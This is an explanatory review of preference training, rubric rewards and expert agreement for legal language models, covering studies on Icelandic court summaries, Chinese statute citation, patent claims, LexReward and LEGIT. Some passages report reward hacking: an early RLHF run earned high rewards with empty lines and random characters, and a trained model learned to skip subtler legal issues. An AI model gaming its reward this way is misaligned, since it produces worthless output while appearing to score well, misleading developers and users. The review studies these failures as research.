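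For the preference stage, the researchers generated summaries with whichever fine-tuned model had the highest ROUGE score, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They do not state how they chose the preferred summary in each pair. They applied DPO to both models but RLHF only to GPT-SW3, because RLHF needed more computing power.

The first attempts at RLHF failed as the theory predicts. The model earned high rewards by producing empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings. Training became stable only after the researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

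One attorney with more than five years' experience and dozens of court cases ranked the five resulting models' summaries of 25 rulings, and scored each summary from 1 to 5 for legal accuracy and for the quality of its Icelandic. Two other legal experts ranked the summaries of five of those rulings.

| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | Legal accuracy | Icelandic | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
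| GPT-SW3, fine-tuning only | 0.283 | 2.68 | 4.04 | 2.36 |
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 0.269 | 2.56 | 3.96 | 2.20 |
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 0.338 | 1.96 | 3.24 | 3.68 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 0.306 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.52 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 0.314 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 3.24 |

Harðarson and colleagues conclude that preference training can improve legal accuracy but does not improve the Icelandic. They are right about the Icelandic, since every preference-trained model scored slightly or clearly lower for language. But only the Llama 2 results support the claim about accuracy. RLHF made GPT-SW3 slightly less accurate, and DPO made it much less accurate.

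Even Llama 2's gain may come partly from less fine-tuning rather than DPO. The fine-tuned models went through the example summaries five times, but the best DPO version of Llama 2 started from a model that had gone through them only once. The researchers found that Llama 2 easily overfitted (learned its examples too closely to do well on new ones).

The automatic scores were misleading. ROUGE ranked the three versions of GPT-SW3 in exactly the reverse of the attorney's order. The DPO version had the best ROUGE score of all five models and the worst legal accuracy. It often scored 1 or 2 for accuracy, but it was also the only model to get full marks for accuracy on any summary.

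A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the case wrong. The attorney found summaries that confused the parties or contradicted themselves about the outcome. One said that a claimant had asked the court to dismiss his own claim. The lawyers' summaries scored 4.8 for accuracy, far above any model's score.

With 25 rulings and one main judge, small differences mean little. The accuracy gap between RLHF and fine-tuning totals three points across all 25 summaries. On the five shared rulings, the two other experts agreed with the attorney that the fine-tuned GPT-SW3 was best, but they ranked its DPO version better than the attorney did (3.2 on average against 4.2, where lower is better).

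### Teaching a model to cite real statutes

Training a model not to invent law is easier than training it to write good summaries, because a statute either contains the quoted article or does not. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this fact to build preference pairs in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered Chinese legal questions. Software looked up the statutes it cited in a database of real ones, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answers to match. For further questions, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo a real provision and had it write both the question and the answer. In each pair, the preferred answer came from GPT-4-turbo and the rejected one from the model being trained.

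The researchers made two changes to ordinary DPO. After each round, they removed the questions that the model could now answer without a false citation and in wording close to the preferred answer, so that later rounds concentrated on the hard ones. They also added a term that directly rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one much more likely. Reproducing the preferred answer matters for statutes, which users often want word for word.

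The models answered 1,988 test questions drawn from a law firm's enquiries and criminal judgments. The main measure was the share of cited statutes with the right name, number and content.

| Training | GLM4 (9 billion parameters) | Qwen2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning and the modified DPO | 38.4% | 27.4% |

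Most of the improvement came from imitation. Ordinary DPO added less than two percentage points to either model, while the modified version added eleven points to one model and three to the other. When Hu and colleagues kept the repeated rounds for GLM4 but stopped removing the easy questions, the score fell from 38.4% to 28.5%, so much of the gain came from the choice of questions. DPO improved relevance more, raising GLM4's score from 5.8 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale.

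The best model got more than 60% of its citations wrong in some respect, and GPT-4o got only 16% fully correct. These models are all old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

Three practising lawyers checked the measures on samples of 100 answers. The citation measure matched their majority verdict 98% of the time. An automatic score for the truth of legal claims followed their ratings less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The researchers report that their model matched or beat GPT-4o in over 75% of direct comparisons. However, GPT-4-turbo judged those comparisons and had also written the answers that the model learned to imitate, so the result may partly reflect a bias toward GPT-4-turbo's own style.

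### Deliberate mistakes

Small models can run on a firm's own computers, which helps keep client documents confidential, but they reason poorly. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to create preference pairs that target a small model's weaknesses.

The small model answers a legal question and explains its reasoning. An auditing model then diagnoses the mistake and writes an instruction that would produce the same mistake on other questions, such as "ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period". A stronger teacher model follows that instruction to write a bad answer to another question, then writes a corrected version. The two answers form a preference pair and differ mainly in one step of the reasoning, so the small model is less likely to learn from differences in length or tone instead.

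Li and colleagues keep only the pairs that confuse the small model. They ask it whether each answer is correct and calculate

$$\text{difficulty}=s(\text{bad answer})-s(\text{corrected answer})$$

where s is the probability that the model gives to "correct" rather than "incorrect". If it gives 0.7 to the bad answer and 0.5 to the corrected one, the difficulty is 0.2, and the pair is useful because the model currently believes the wrong argument. A pair stays in the data if its difficulty exceeds a set threshold.

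The tests were yes-or-no questions about legal documents. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter teacher improved from 79% to 96% on consumer contracts and from 47% to 85% on privacy policies. These gains reflect both fine-tuning and DPO. Li and colleagues also found that adding DPO gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning alone in every setting they tried, so their evidence for preference training is more consistent than the Icelandic study's.

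The answers improved more reliably than the explanations. A separate LLM judge checked each explanation and failed any that contained an error. On Sara Entailment, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a set of legal rules, the same small model gave the right verdict 73% of the time, but only 42% of its explanations passed. The judge had just 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues report no check of its verdicts by lawyers, so the true share of sound explanations could be higher or lower.

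The choice of teacher also affected the results. The small model scored 85% on privacy policies with the 30-billion-parameter model as its teacher, but 60% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself scored only 67% on that task, against 83% for the other teacher. A small model that learns from a teacher's preferences seems to acquire the teacher's weaknesses, so a firm would have to test the teacher on the kind of documents the firm handles before relying on it.

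### Weighting mistakes by severity

In *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026) try to account for how bad the losing answer in each preference pair is. They work on patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects. Claim 1 might cover a chair with four legs, and claim 2 "the chair of claim 1, wherein the legs fold". Claim 2 depends on claim 1 and must be narrower. If claim 1 breaks off halfway, every claim that depends on it fails too, whereas a missing semicolon does little harm.

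The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on granted US patents, with an extra component that picks the earlier claim on which each new one depends. Granted patents contain few examples of bad drafting, so the model then generated its own. A formula scored each attempt from 0 to 4.5, and the researchers used the scores to build 5,417 preference pairs, with either the granted claims or the model's better attempt as the winner. They then multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by

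$$\omega = 1-\frac{\text{score of the rejected claims}}{4.5}$$

A rejected attempt that scored 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one that scored 3.6 gets 0.2, so the worse attempt counts four times as much.

Without the severity weights, DPO badly damaged the model. Only 31.6% of its outputs were complete sets of claims, compared with 84.2% with the weights. But the weights also make the updates smaller overall. When Yoo and colleagues shrank the updates of ordinary DPO by the same amount without regard to severity, 71.4% of outputs were complete. Smaller updates therefore account for about three quarters of the improvement, and weighting by severity accounts for at most the rest. The team ran each version once, so the remaining gap of 13 points could partly be luck.

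The researchers describe the weight as the degree of statutory violation, which overstates what it measures. One part of the score does track a common ground for rejection in US law, which is referring to "the hinge" without first introducing "a hinge". But the largest part, 1.5 of the 4.5 points, is for having the same number of claims as the granted patent, and other points depend on length and shared vocabulary. A competent attorney who covered the same invention in eight claims instead of fourteen would lose points without breaking any rule. Even the granted claims scored only about 85 out of 100 when the researchers compared them with themselves.

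Human ratings give the method better support. A patent attorney with eight years' experience and a researcher with a doctorate in patent law rated outputs for 200 patents without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the full method scored 4.21 for structure and 3.89 for substance, against 3.62 and 3.41 for a model with only standard fine-tuning. The raters agreed well (kappa 0.67). However, they did not rate the model just before preference training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from preference training and how much from the special training in claim structure.

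### Rewards for checkable answers

If ordinary DPO adds so little over imitation, a developer might prefer to skip preferences and reward the model for getting the answer right. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, did this for Chinese law with tasks such as predicting the charge, the applicable articles and the sentence. They also wanted the model's reasoning to contribute to its answer, so their reward is

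$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{legal}}\times\sigma(0.2\,\Delta Q)$$

R_format rewards the required layout, and R_legal is the score for the final answer. ΔQ measures how much the written reasoning raises the model's confidence in that answer, compared with answering without it. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ turns a number into a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer receives 73% of its legal reward when ΔQ is 5, but only 27% when the reasoning makes the model less confident and ΔQ is −5.

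Dai and colleagues compared this method with DPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average score on the five kinds of task used in training rose from 64.2 to 68.4 with DPO and to 72.2 with their method. On five tests from another benchmark, DPO lowered the average from 81.0 to 77.8, while their method raised it to 82.9. DPO did not harm a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, and that model did better on sentencing with DPO than with the new reward. The researchers do not explain where the DPO pairs came from, so the DPO results may reflect poor pairs as much as preference training itself.

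Neither part of the reward reliably separates good legal reasoning from bad. R_legal is zero for a wrong answer, which makes the whole reward zero, so a careful argument for the losing side earns no more than an invented one. ΔQ measures the model's confidence, not the soundness of its reasoning, so an imaginary precedent can raise the reward by making the model surer of the correct charge.

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also assess the reasoning directly. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese multiple-choice questions, mostly from a public collection. The reward is 0.9 for the right option, 0.1 for the right format and up to 0.2 for legal validity, which another model scores by comparing the reasoning with the expected solution. A correctly formatted answer with the right option therefore earns 1.0 out of 1.2 even if its reasoning is worthless.

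The small reward for valid reasoning matters more than its weight suggests, because the training algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose four answers all choose the right option in the right format, but only two have valid reasoning. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO usually subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the well-reasoned answers +1 and the others −1. The difference is as large as if two of the four had chosen the wrong option. The model can therefore still learn to reason better on questions it already gets right. On harder questions, choosing the right option affects the scores more than valid reasoning does.

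After both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Unilaw-R1 beat the general model it started from by an average of 6.6% on two Chinese legal benchmarks. But Unilaw-R1 and Legal∆ both need questions with an answer key. There is no key for the nine-year supply contract, or for which of two letters to a landlord is more likely to get the deposit back. A model that checks reasoning against an exam solution also has trouble with a sound argument the examiner did not think of. *LexReward* uses reward models built on rubrics to try to capture some of what an answer key misses.

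### Who made the labels?

The researchers in the five experiments with preference pairs did not report asking a lawyer to choose the better of two answers for training. The SaulLM researchers used a Mixtral model to choose the preferred answers. Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues decided in advance to prefer the stronger model's corrected answer, and the researchers behind the patent method used a formula.

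Before training, lawyers had written the Icelandic court summaries and, presumably, most of the granted patent claims. But a good document that a lawyer wrote for one purpose does not show which of two flawed drafts the same lawyer would rather correct. After training, a total of eight lawyers and other legal experts in three of the studies rated outputs or checked the automatic measures.

Cost is the obvious obstacle to using expert feedback. Harðarson and colleagues wanted it earlier in the process but noted the expense. Checking the 5,417 patent pairs at the pace of the law students who verified pairs for Huang and colleagues would take one person roughly 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

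These experiments test whether a legal model improves when it is trained on preference labels produced by another model or a formula. The researchers never collected lawyers' preferences for training, so the small gains from ordinary DPO do not show how much those preferences would help. Training on lawyers' labels could work better because lawyers could notice when a summary names the wrong party as the winner, an error ROUGE largely misses. It could also work worse if the lawyers disagreed so often that the model had no consistent standard to learn.

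## How can "a better legal answer" be broken into criteria?

A preference pair does not record why one answer won, so a reward model has to infer the reason from many labels and can get it wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that reward models trained on overall preferences tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and individual annotators' biases.

Whoever writes a rubric has to state what makes an answer better before grading starts, and anyone who doubts a score can look up which criteria the answer failed.

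### Rubrics as a reward

Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into a general training method. Their basic formula is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The value c_j is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. A check against an answer key is the simplest rubric, with a single criterion.

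The researchers used seven to 20 model-written criteria for each question in medicine and science. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about common errors 0.9. In another version, an LLM judge gave one mark from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, without a formula. This version gave the best results overall, which suggests the fixed weights were not ideal.

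On a set of 1,000 medical questions, a model trained on an LLM judge's overall marks scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer, to 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one, and to 35.9% when it had a rubric derived from the reference answer. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well, because a criterion such as "contains correct information" does not specify which information to look for. The models were small and are now dated.

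### The weights decide the winner

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 649 legal questions. Practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed the national bar examination wrote its 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors. An example from the paper, on Chinese property law, shows how much depends on these weights.

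A car owner mortgages the car to B, who registers the mortgage. The owner then pledges the car to C and hands it over. D repairs the car and keeps it until someone pays the bill. The question is who gets paid first when the car is sold. One model's answer correctly ranked D's lien first, B's mortgage second and C's pledge third. It explained why each claim outranks the next but cited no articles. It earned 26 points, ten for the ranking and eight for each of the two explanations.

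Suppose another model writes: "Under Article 456 of the Civil Code, D's lien comes first. Article 415 ranks a mortgage and a pledge by the time of registration or delivery. Check the registration records before distributing the money." This answer has better sources, but the reader still has to work out whether B or C is second. The table simplifies the rubric to six criteria and adds two hypothetical sets of weights, one for a client who wants to know who gets paid and one for a supervising lawyer who wants to check the law herself.

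| Criterion | First answer | Second answer | Client's weight | Lawyer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks all three creditors | Yes | No | 10 | 4 |
| Says that the lien comes first | Yes | Yes | 8 | 4 |
| Explains why B comes before C | Yes | No | 8 | 4 |
| Cites Article 456 | No | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| Cites Article 415 | No | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| Advises checking the records | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |

The first answer wins by 26 points to 14 with the client's weights, but the second wins by 24 to 12 with the lawyer's. Although the graders agree on all 12 verdicts in the table, the different weights reverse the preference pair, so DPO would train the model in the opposite direction.

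Giving every criterion equal weight is still a choice about how much each one matters. With equal weights, the second answer wins by four criteria to three, because two citations and a piece of routine advice together count for more than the ranking the client asked for. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same fault in a simpler case, where an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

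Yang and colleagues then measured the effect of changing only the weights, with the criteria and verdicts fixed, on six general benchmarks. A language model compared the criteria two at a time, and the researchers calculated weights from its choices. Compared with equal weights, these weights raised the share of pairs in which the rubric picked the benchmark's preferred answer from 72.0% to 76.2% on the benchmark that gained most, and from 80.5% to 81.8% on the one that gained least. When the model assigned all the weights at once, accuracy barely improved and sometimes fell. The researchers caution that a model may not know enough to weigh criteria in specialised fields.

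Other experiments found that weights mattered less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from changing how the scores are combined, and concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a benchmark's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings compared with equal weights, and made no difference in two. One explanation is that a weight affects a comparison only if the answers differ on that criterion. Both answers about the car say that the lien comes first, so that criterion cannot affect which answer wins, however large its weight.

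In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), three AI systems kept the same ranking under four alternative weightings, and their average scores moved by less than 1.5 points. This is reassuring for ranking systems but less so for training, because reversals on individual questions can cancel out in an average, whereas a model trained on preference pairs learns from each pair.

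Developers can at least test their weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance and compares their order with an expert panel's views. It also calculates how much of the score an answer keeps after failing one essential criterion. If a panel considered only the ranking of the creditors essential, an answer that failed this criterion but met every other would keep 69% of the points under the client's weights and 87.5% under the lawyer's, even though the client still wouldn't know who gets paid.

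### LexReward's three dimensions

For Chinese law, Cai and colleagues tried to define legal quality as a whole before writing any rubrics. In their *LexReward* project, legal experts listed what a good legal answer requires. They then compared models' answers with reference answers, noted the errors and added the requirements their list had missed. The paper does not state how many experts took part or whether they were practising lawyers, professors or judges. The resulting definition has three dimensions.

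| Dimension | Criteria | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Legal vocabulary, control of subjective words, links between sentences, sentence structure, usual combinations of words | Statistical distance from court documents |
| Element | Subjects (the people and organisations, with their roles), facts, statutes, decisions | LLM judge |
| Chain | Order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning | Fixed rules if the task prescribes the steps, otherwise an LLM judge |

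The Style reward needs no judge. The researchers took statistics from 1,000 authentic Chinese judgments and measured how far an answer departs from them:

$$R_{\text{Style}}(y)=-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{d_k(y)}{s_k}$$

where d_k is the distance between answer y and the judgments on feature k, and s_k is the average distance for 986 authentic court texts. Dividing by s_k puts the five features on the same scale. For example, sentences in the judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. If an answer's sentences average 30 characters with a standard deviation of 20, the distance is

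$$\sqrt{(64.7-30)^2+(45.3-20)^2}\approx 42.9$$

For this feature s_k is 26.06, so the answer is about 1.65 times as far from the norm as a typical court text. Because the score averages five features, the answer's short sentences lower it by 0.33 points. The court texts score −1 on average, because each departs from the norm too. An answer that matched every average exactly would score 0, higher than most real judgments.

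For Element, an LLM judge scores each of the four criteria from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. Under the prompt's scale for statutes, an answer that cites "relevant law" scores very low, one that gives the law's name and article number scores high, and one that also states the content of the rule scores highest. According to the paper, the reward is the plain average of the four scores, but the judge is also prompted to compute a weighted score that gives more weight to the criteria most central to the question. For Chain, the judge looks for specific defects, such as a step that relies on a later one or a missing link between a breach of contract and the loss.

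To make preference pairs, the researchers had five small open models answer each question and scored the answers on one dimension at a time. They paired the best answer with the nearest one below it, high-scoring answers with middling ones, and middling ones with much worse ones. They discarded any question on which all five answers tied.

Ties are common with rubrics, because two answers of different quality often meet the same criteria. Cai and colleagues therefore used the pairs to train a separate reward model for each dimension, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. These models, which they call LexRM, give continuous scores, so they can separate answers that tie on the rubric.

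Running three reward models is expensive, so the researchers also merged them. They calculated how training had changed each model's parameters and added all three sets of changes to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+(\theta_{\text{Style}}-\theta_0)+(\theta_{\text{Element}}-\theta_0)+(\theta_{\text{Chain}}-\theta_0)$$

θ₀ stands for the parameters of the starting model, and the other symbols for those of the trained models. The three sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, which gave some hope that they would not interfere with one another.

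### Choosing answers and training models with LexReward

Cai and colleagues first used the rewards to choose between finished answers. The Style figures in the next table show how often a reward picked an authentic court text over a model's imitation of it. The Element and Chain figures are test scores for the answers each reward picked from five candidates. Skywork is a general reward model of the same size, trained on far more data.

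| Method of choosing | Style (%) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, or the average of the five candidates | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| LexRM for that dimension | 81.75 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| LexRM, merged | 69.75 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The reward models beat the rubrics that had produced their training data, as the researchers had hoped. But the general model did better than the specialised one on Element (68.0 against 66.3) and nearly as well on the other two dimensions. The expert taxonomy seems to have reduced the amount of training data needed more than it improved the choice of answers.

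Merging kept most of the gain on Element but lost 12 points of accuracy on Style and most of the gain on Chain. Cai and colleagues gave the three dimensions equal weight in the merger and left the search for better weights to future work.

The Element test is narrower than the dimension, since it measures only whether the chosen answer gives the right articles, charge, prison term, case analysis or calculation. When the researchers chose answers by the statutes criterion alone, the average score was 59.95, almost the same as with all four criteria. Choosing by the subjects criterion alone gave 49.57, no better than the average candidate. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether rewarding an accurate account of the parties improves legal answers.

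The researchers then used the rewards to train Qwen3-8B. They applied DPO directly. For GRPO, they first fine-tuned the model on the answers with the highest rubric scores, then compared LexRM with a simpler reward. For Style, the simpler reward was based on word overlap with a reference text, and for the other two dimensions it was based on whether the final outcome was correct.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
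|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO with the simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

DPO improved the model on all three dimensions, but less than training it to imitate the best-scoring answers did. GRPO with LexRM gave the best results throughout. Its clearest gains were on Element, where accuracy on prison terms rose from 46.8% after fine-tuning to 56.7%, and accuracy on financial calculations rose from 81.8% to 89.8%.

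Cai and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that the benefit comes from supervising the reasoning that leads to an answer. On Chain, which measures reasoning most directly, GRPO with LexRM improved on fine-tuning by just 0.4 points, and the large gains came on questions with a checkable result. They also trained a separate model for each dimension and tested it only on that dimension, so a model with better style may have become worse at law without the tests detecting it.

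### Does the Style reward only teach a model to sound like a court?

The formula for Style does not include the question, so an elegant answer about mortgages would get the same Style reward if the user had asked about divorce. The vocabulary feature compares an answer's legal terms with their frequencies across all 1,000 judgments, so an answer can score higher by using a wider range of terms than its question needs. A tenant who asks about a deposit would probably not value sentences of 65 characters.

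A defender of the reward could reply that legal style is part of legal competence. *CLASE* (Ma, Ye and Xie, 2026), the paper behind the Style test, argues this and reports that models that overdo formality write verbose or archaic prose, which often leads them to invent legal concepts. For the test pairs, one model rewrote passages from judgments in everyday language, and another rewrote the results as legal prose. A reward that prefers the original passage to the second model's version therefore penalises at least some bad imitations of judicial prose.

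Two legal experts scored 200 restored passages for style. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and can also account for how far apart two scores are. This suggests that experts can judge legal style fairly consistently. But Ma and colleagues think style depends on tacit knowledge that is hard to capture in explicit rubrics, which is a reason not to reduce it to five statistics.

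The reply works for a model that drafts judgments, since the passages came from the reasoning sections of judgments, but much less well for one that advises clients. For that use, the better defence of LexReward is that it scores Style separately, so a developer can give Style little or no weight. Separate scores also show when a polished answer is wrong. On LexRubric, GPT-5.2 earned 86.0% of the points for clarity and structure but only 37.8% of the points for legal accuracy. Chen and colleagues define clarity partly as matching the technical depth to the user, which is closer to what the tenant needs than resemblance to a judgment.

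These scores depend on an LLM judge, but its task is narrower than marking a whole answer. It agreed with human legal experts on 79% of individual criteria (kappa 0.589).

### LEGIT turns a judgment into a tree of issues

A court's judgment can supply a rubric, so nobody has to write the criteria by hand. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract rubrics from 24,406 Korean district court judgments, and corrected the 300 test cases themselves. Their dataset is called LEGIT, short for "legal issue trees".

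In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue for payment after a man's death. Their claim is the root of the tree. The first branch is whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether it was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Each requirement is a separate issue, and whether the cause was external depends on whether the man choked or had an existing condition. For every issue, the tree records a party's argument and the court's conclusion.

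The model under test receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the court's order with reasons. It can earn ten points:

$$\text{score}=5\,o+2\,\frac{n_{\text{covered}}}{N}+3\,\frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

o is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 otherwise. N is the number of issues below the root, n_covered is how many of them the answer discusses, and n_correct is how many it discusses and decides as the court did. If two answers both predict that the court will dismiss the claim, the one that works through the conditions of the policy scores higher. Lee and colleagues gave the order half the points because predicting it is the purpose of the task. They chose the weights on principle and did not fit them to lawyers' preferences.

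Seven licensed Korean lawyers, split into two groups that could not communicate, tested whether people could apply these rubrics consistently. Both groups checked the same answers to 44 problems, which contained 300 issues in total. For each issue, the lawyers recorded whether the answer raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. Their guidelines were to be lenient about the wording of an argument but strict about amounts, dates and legal effects. The scores calculated from the two groups' verdicts agreed with an alpha of 0.87, well above the usual threshold of 0.67.

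Such high agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that the lawyers agreed about the law, since they only compared an answer with a ruling in front of them. The researchers did not ask them how good the answer was overall or whether the court had been right.

LLM judges did the same task less reliably. The commercial GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, while the open Gemma 3 models reached 0.53 with 12 billion parameters and 0.20 with 4 billion. All of these models are now out of date. In the error analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash was too generous and accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different. Even so, LLM judges agreed with one another more when they checked the issues one by one than when they gave the whole judgment a single mark from 0 to 10.

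Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 4.02 points to 4.77, compared with 4.31 when the reward depended only on the order. Surprisingly, the model rewarded for both the issues and the order was also better at predicting the order. This is stronger evidence than the Chain results that rewarding the reasoning can help, although the researchers trained each version only once.

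However, the model discussed fewer issues after training. Lee and colleagues think it learned to avoid the subtler ones, because a mistake on a small issue can lead to a wrong conclusion on the larger issue it falls under. A lawyer would often rather see a doubtful issue raised and decided wrongly than left out.

### A sound dissent loses points

LEGIT treats the court's conclusion on each issue as correct, so it has the same problem as a grader who marks essays by the *Lochner* ruling. Suppose the insurance case has four issues below the root: whether the policy covers the death, and the three conditions. The court finds that the cause was not external and dismisses the claim. A careful answer discusses all four issues and agrees with the court on two. It concludes from the paramedics' report that the man choked, that the cause was therefore external, and that the company must pay. It scores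 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. A thin answer that predicts dismissal and says only that the policy does not cover the death scores 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25.

Lee and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by keeping only judgments in which, as they put it, the law determines the order. They excluded criminal cases and any judgment containing the Korean terms for damages, shares of negligence or liability, or compensation for pain and suffering. This filter removes many cases in which the court had discretion over an amount, but not those in which another court could have read a clause differently or believed a different witness. The insurance case passed the filter, although its outcome depended on disputed evidence about how a man died.

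A stronger reply is that LEGIT tests prediction, for which the ruling is the right reference answer. The objection then applies to using the same score for a model that advises on an appeal or drafts arguments for the losing side. A developer of such a model could keep the points for covering the issues, drop the points for the order, and give credit for a well-supported conclusion on a contested issue, whichever side it favours.

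Someone would have to decide which issues are contested, because a single judgment does not show which of its conclusions other courts might reject. For LexRubric, several legal experts drafted criteria for each question and then consolidated them. Graders do not compare answers with a single reference answer, but the experts wrote one before drafting the criteria, so their view of a contested question could still enter the rubric. The work cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or roughly $177 each, and only 649 passed the final checks.

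## How far do legal experts agree about legal answers?

Researchers can find out which legal questions are contested by having several legal experts judge the same material separately and comparing their verdicts. Such studies have reported agreement scores from 0.24 to 1.0. Much of that range comes from differences in the statistic and material used, so the scores mean little without knowing how each study was designed.

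### Strict and lenient experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as a credit-scoring tool. Six legal experts, who were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts, with three experts scoring each one. Scores ranged from 1 (a very low probability that the system complies with a particular article of the Act) to 5 (a very high probability).

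The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just under the usual threshold of 0.67. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement and too low for strong conclusions. The experts differed most over an excerpt on credit scoring and Article 9, which requires a risk management system, with scores of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark compares models with the median score, which for this excerpt is 5, or very probably compliant, and doesn't reflect the third expert's opposite view. The experts could also mark a score as difficult, but they rarely did, so these marks would have been a poor way to find the disputed excerpts.

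Two of the six experts caused much of the variation. One tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. The researchers were right to keep both experts' scores, because removing outliers makes almost any panel look consistent.

A strict expert and a lenient one may rank answers identically. If the strict expert scores two answers 2 and 4, and the lenient one scores them 3 and 5, they disagree on both scores but produce the same preference pair. This is an argument for collecting comparisons instead of scores.

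Comparisons do not help if the experts prefer different kinds of answer. For *LAiW*, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023) had three graduate students in criminal law compare the answers of six models with reference answers. For 50 criminal cases, the reference answer was the court's own reasoning, and the students judged completeness, relevance and accuracy. For 50 legal consultation questions, they judged fluency, relevance and understanding of the issue. Expert A preferred the reasoning of Fuzi-Mingcha, a small legal model of the time, to the court's in 37 of the 50 criminal cases, Expert B in 13 and Expert C in 47.

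The agreement scores for the six models ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 on judicial reasoning and from 0.52 to 0.80 on consultations. Dai and colleagues explain that the students judged consultation answers more by fluency, which is easier to assess than legal logic. The higher consultation scores may therefore mean that the students agreed about the quality of the writing rather than about the law.

The paper does not define its agreement score, but the figures fit the average raw agreement between pairs of students. The score cannot be an average of Cohen's kappa, because with verdicts as lopsided as those on Fuzi-Mingcha, the average kappa could not exceed about 0.19, and the reported score is 0.52. When three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so average raw agreement cannot fall below 0.33, and three people tossing coins would average 0.50. If the score is raw agreement,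 0.52 means that all three students agreed on only 14 of the 50 cases. Correcting for chance with each student's published preferences lowers the averages to roughly 0.11 for judicial reasoning and 0.23 for consultations. Agreement is still lower for judicial reasoning, but it is low for both.

### Do models fail where experts disagree?

French courts often apply a rule of the Civil Code without citing the article. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired 1,015 passages from court decisions with articles the passages might apply. Two team members trained in French civil law judged whether the passage in each pair applied the article. They disagreed on 339 pairs (33%), which another legally trained member then decided.

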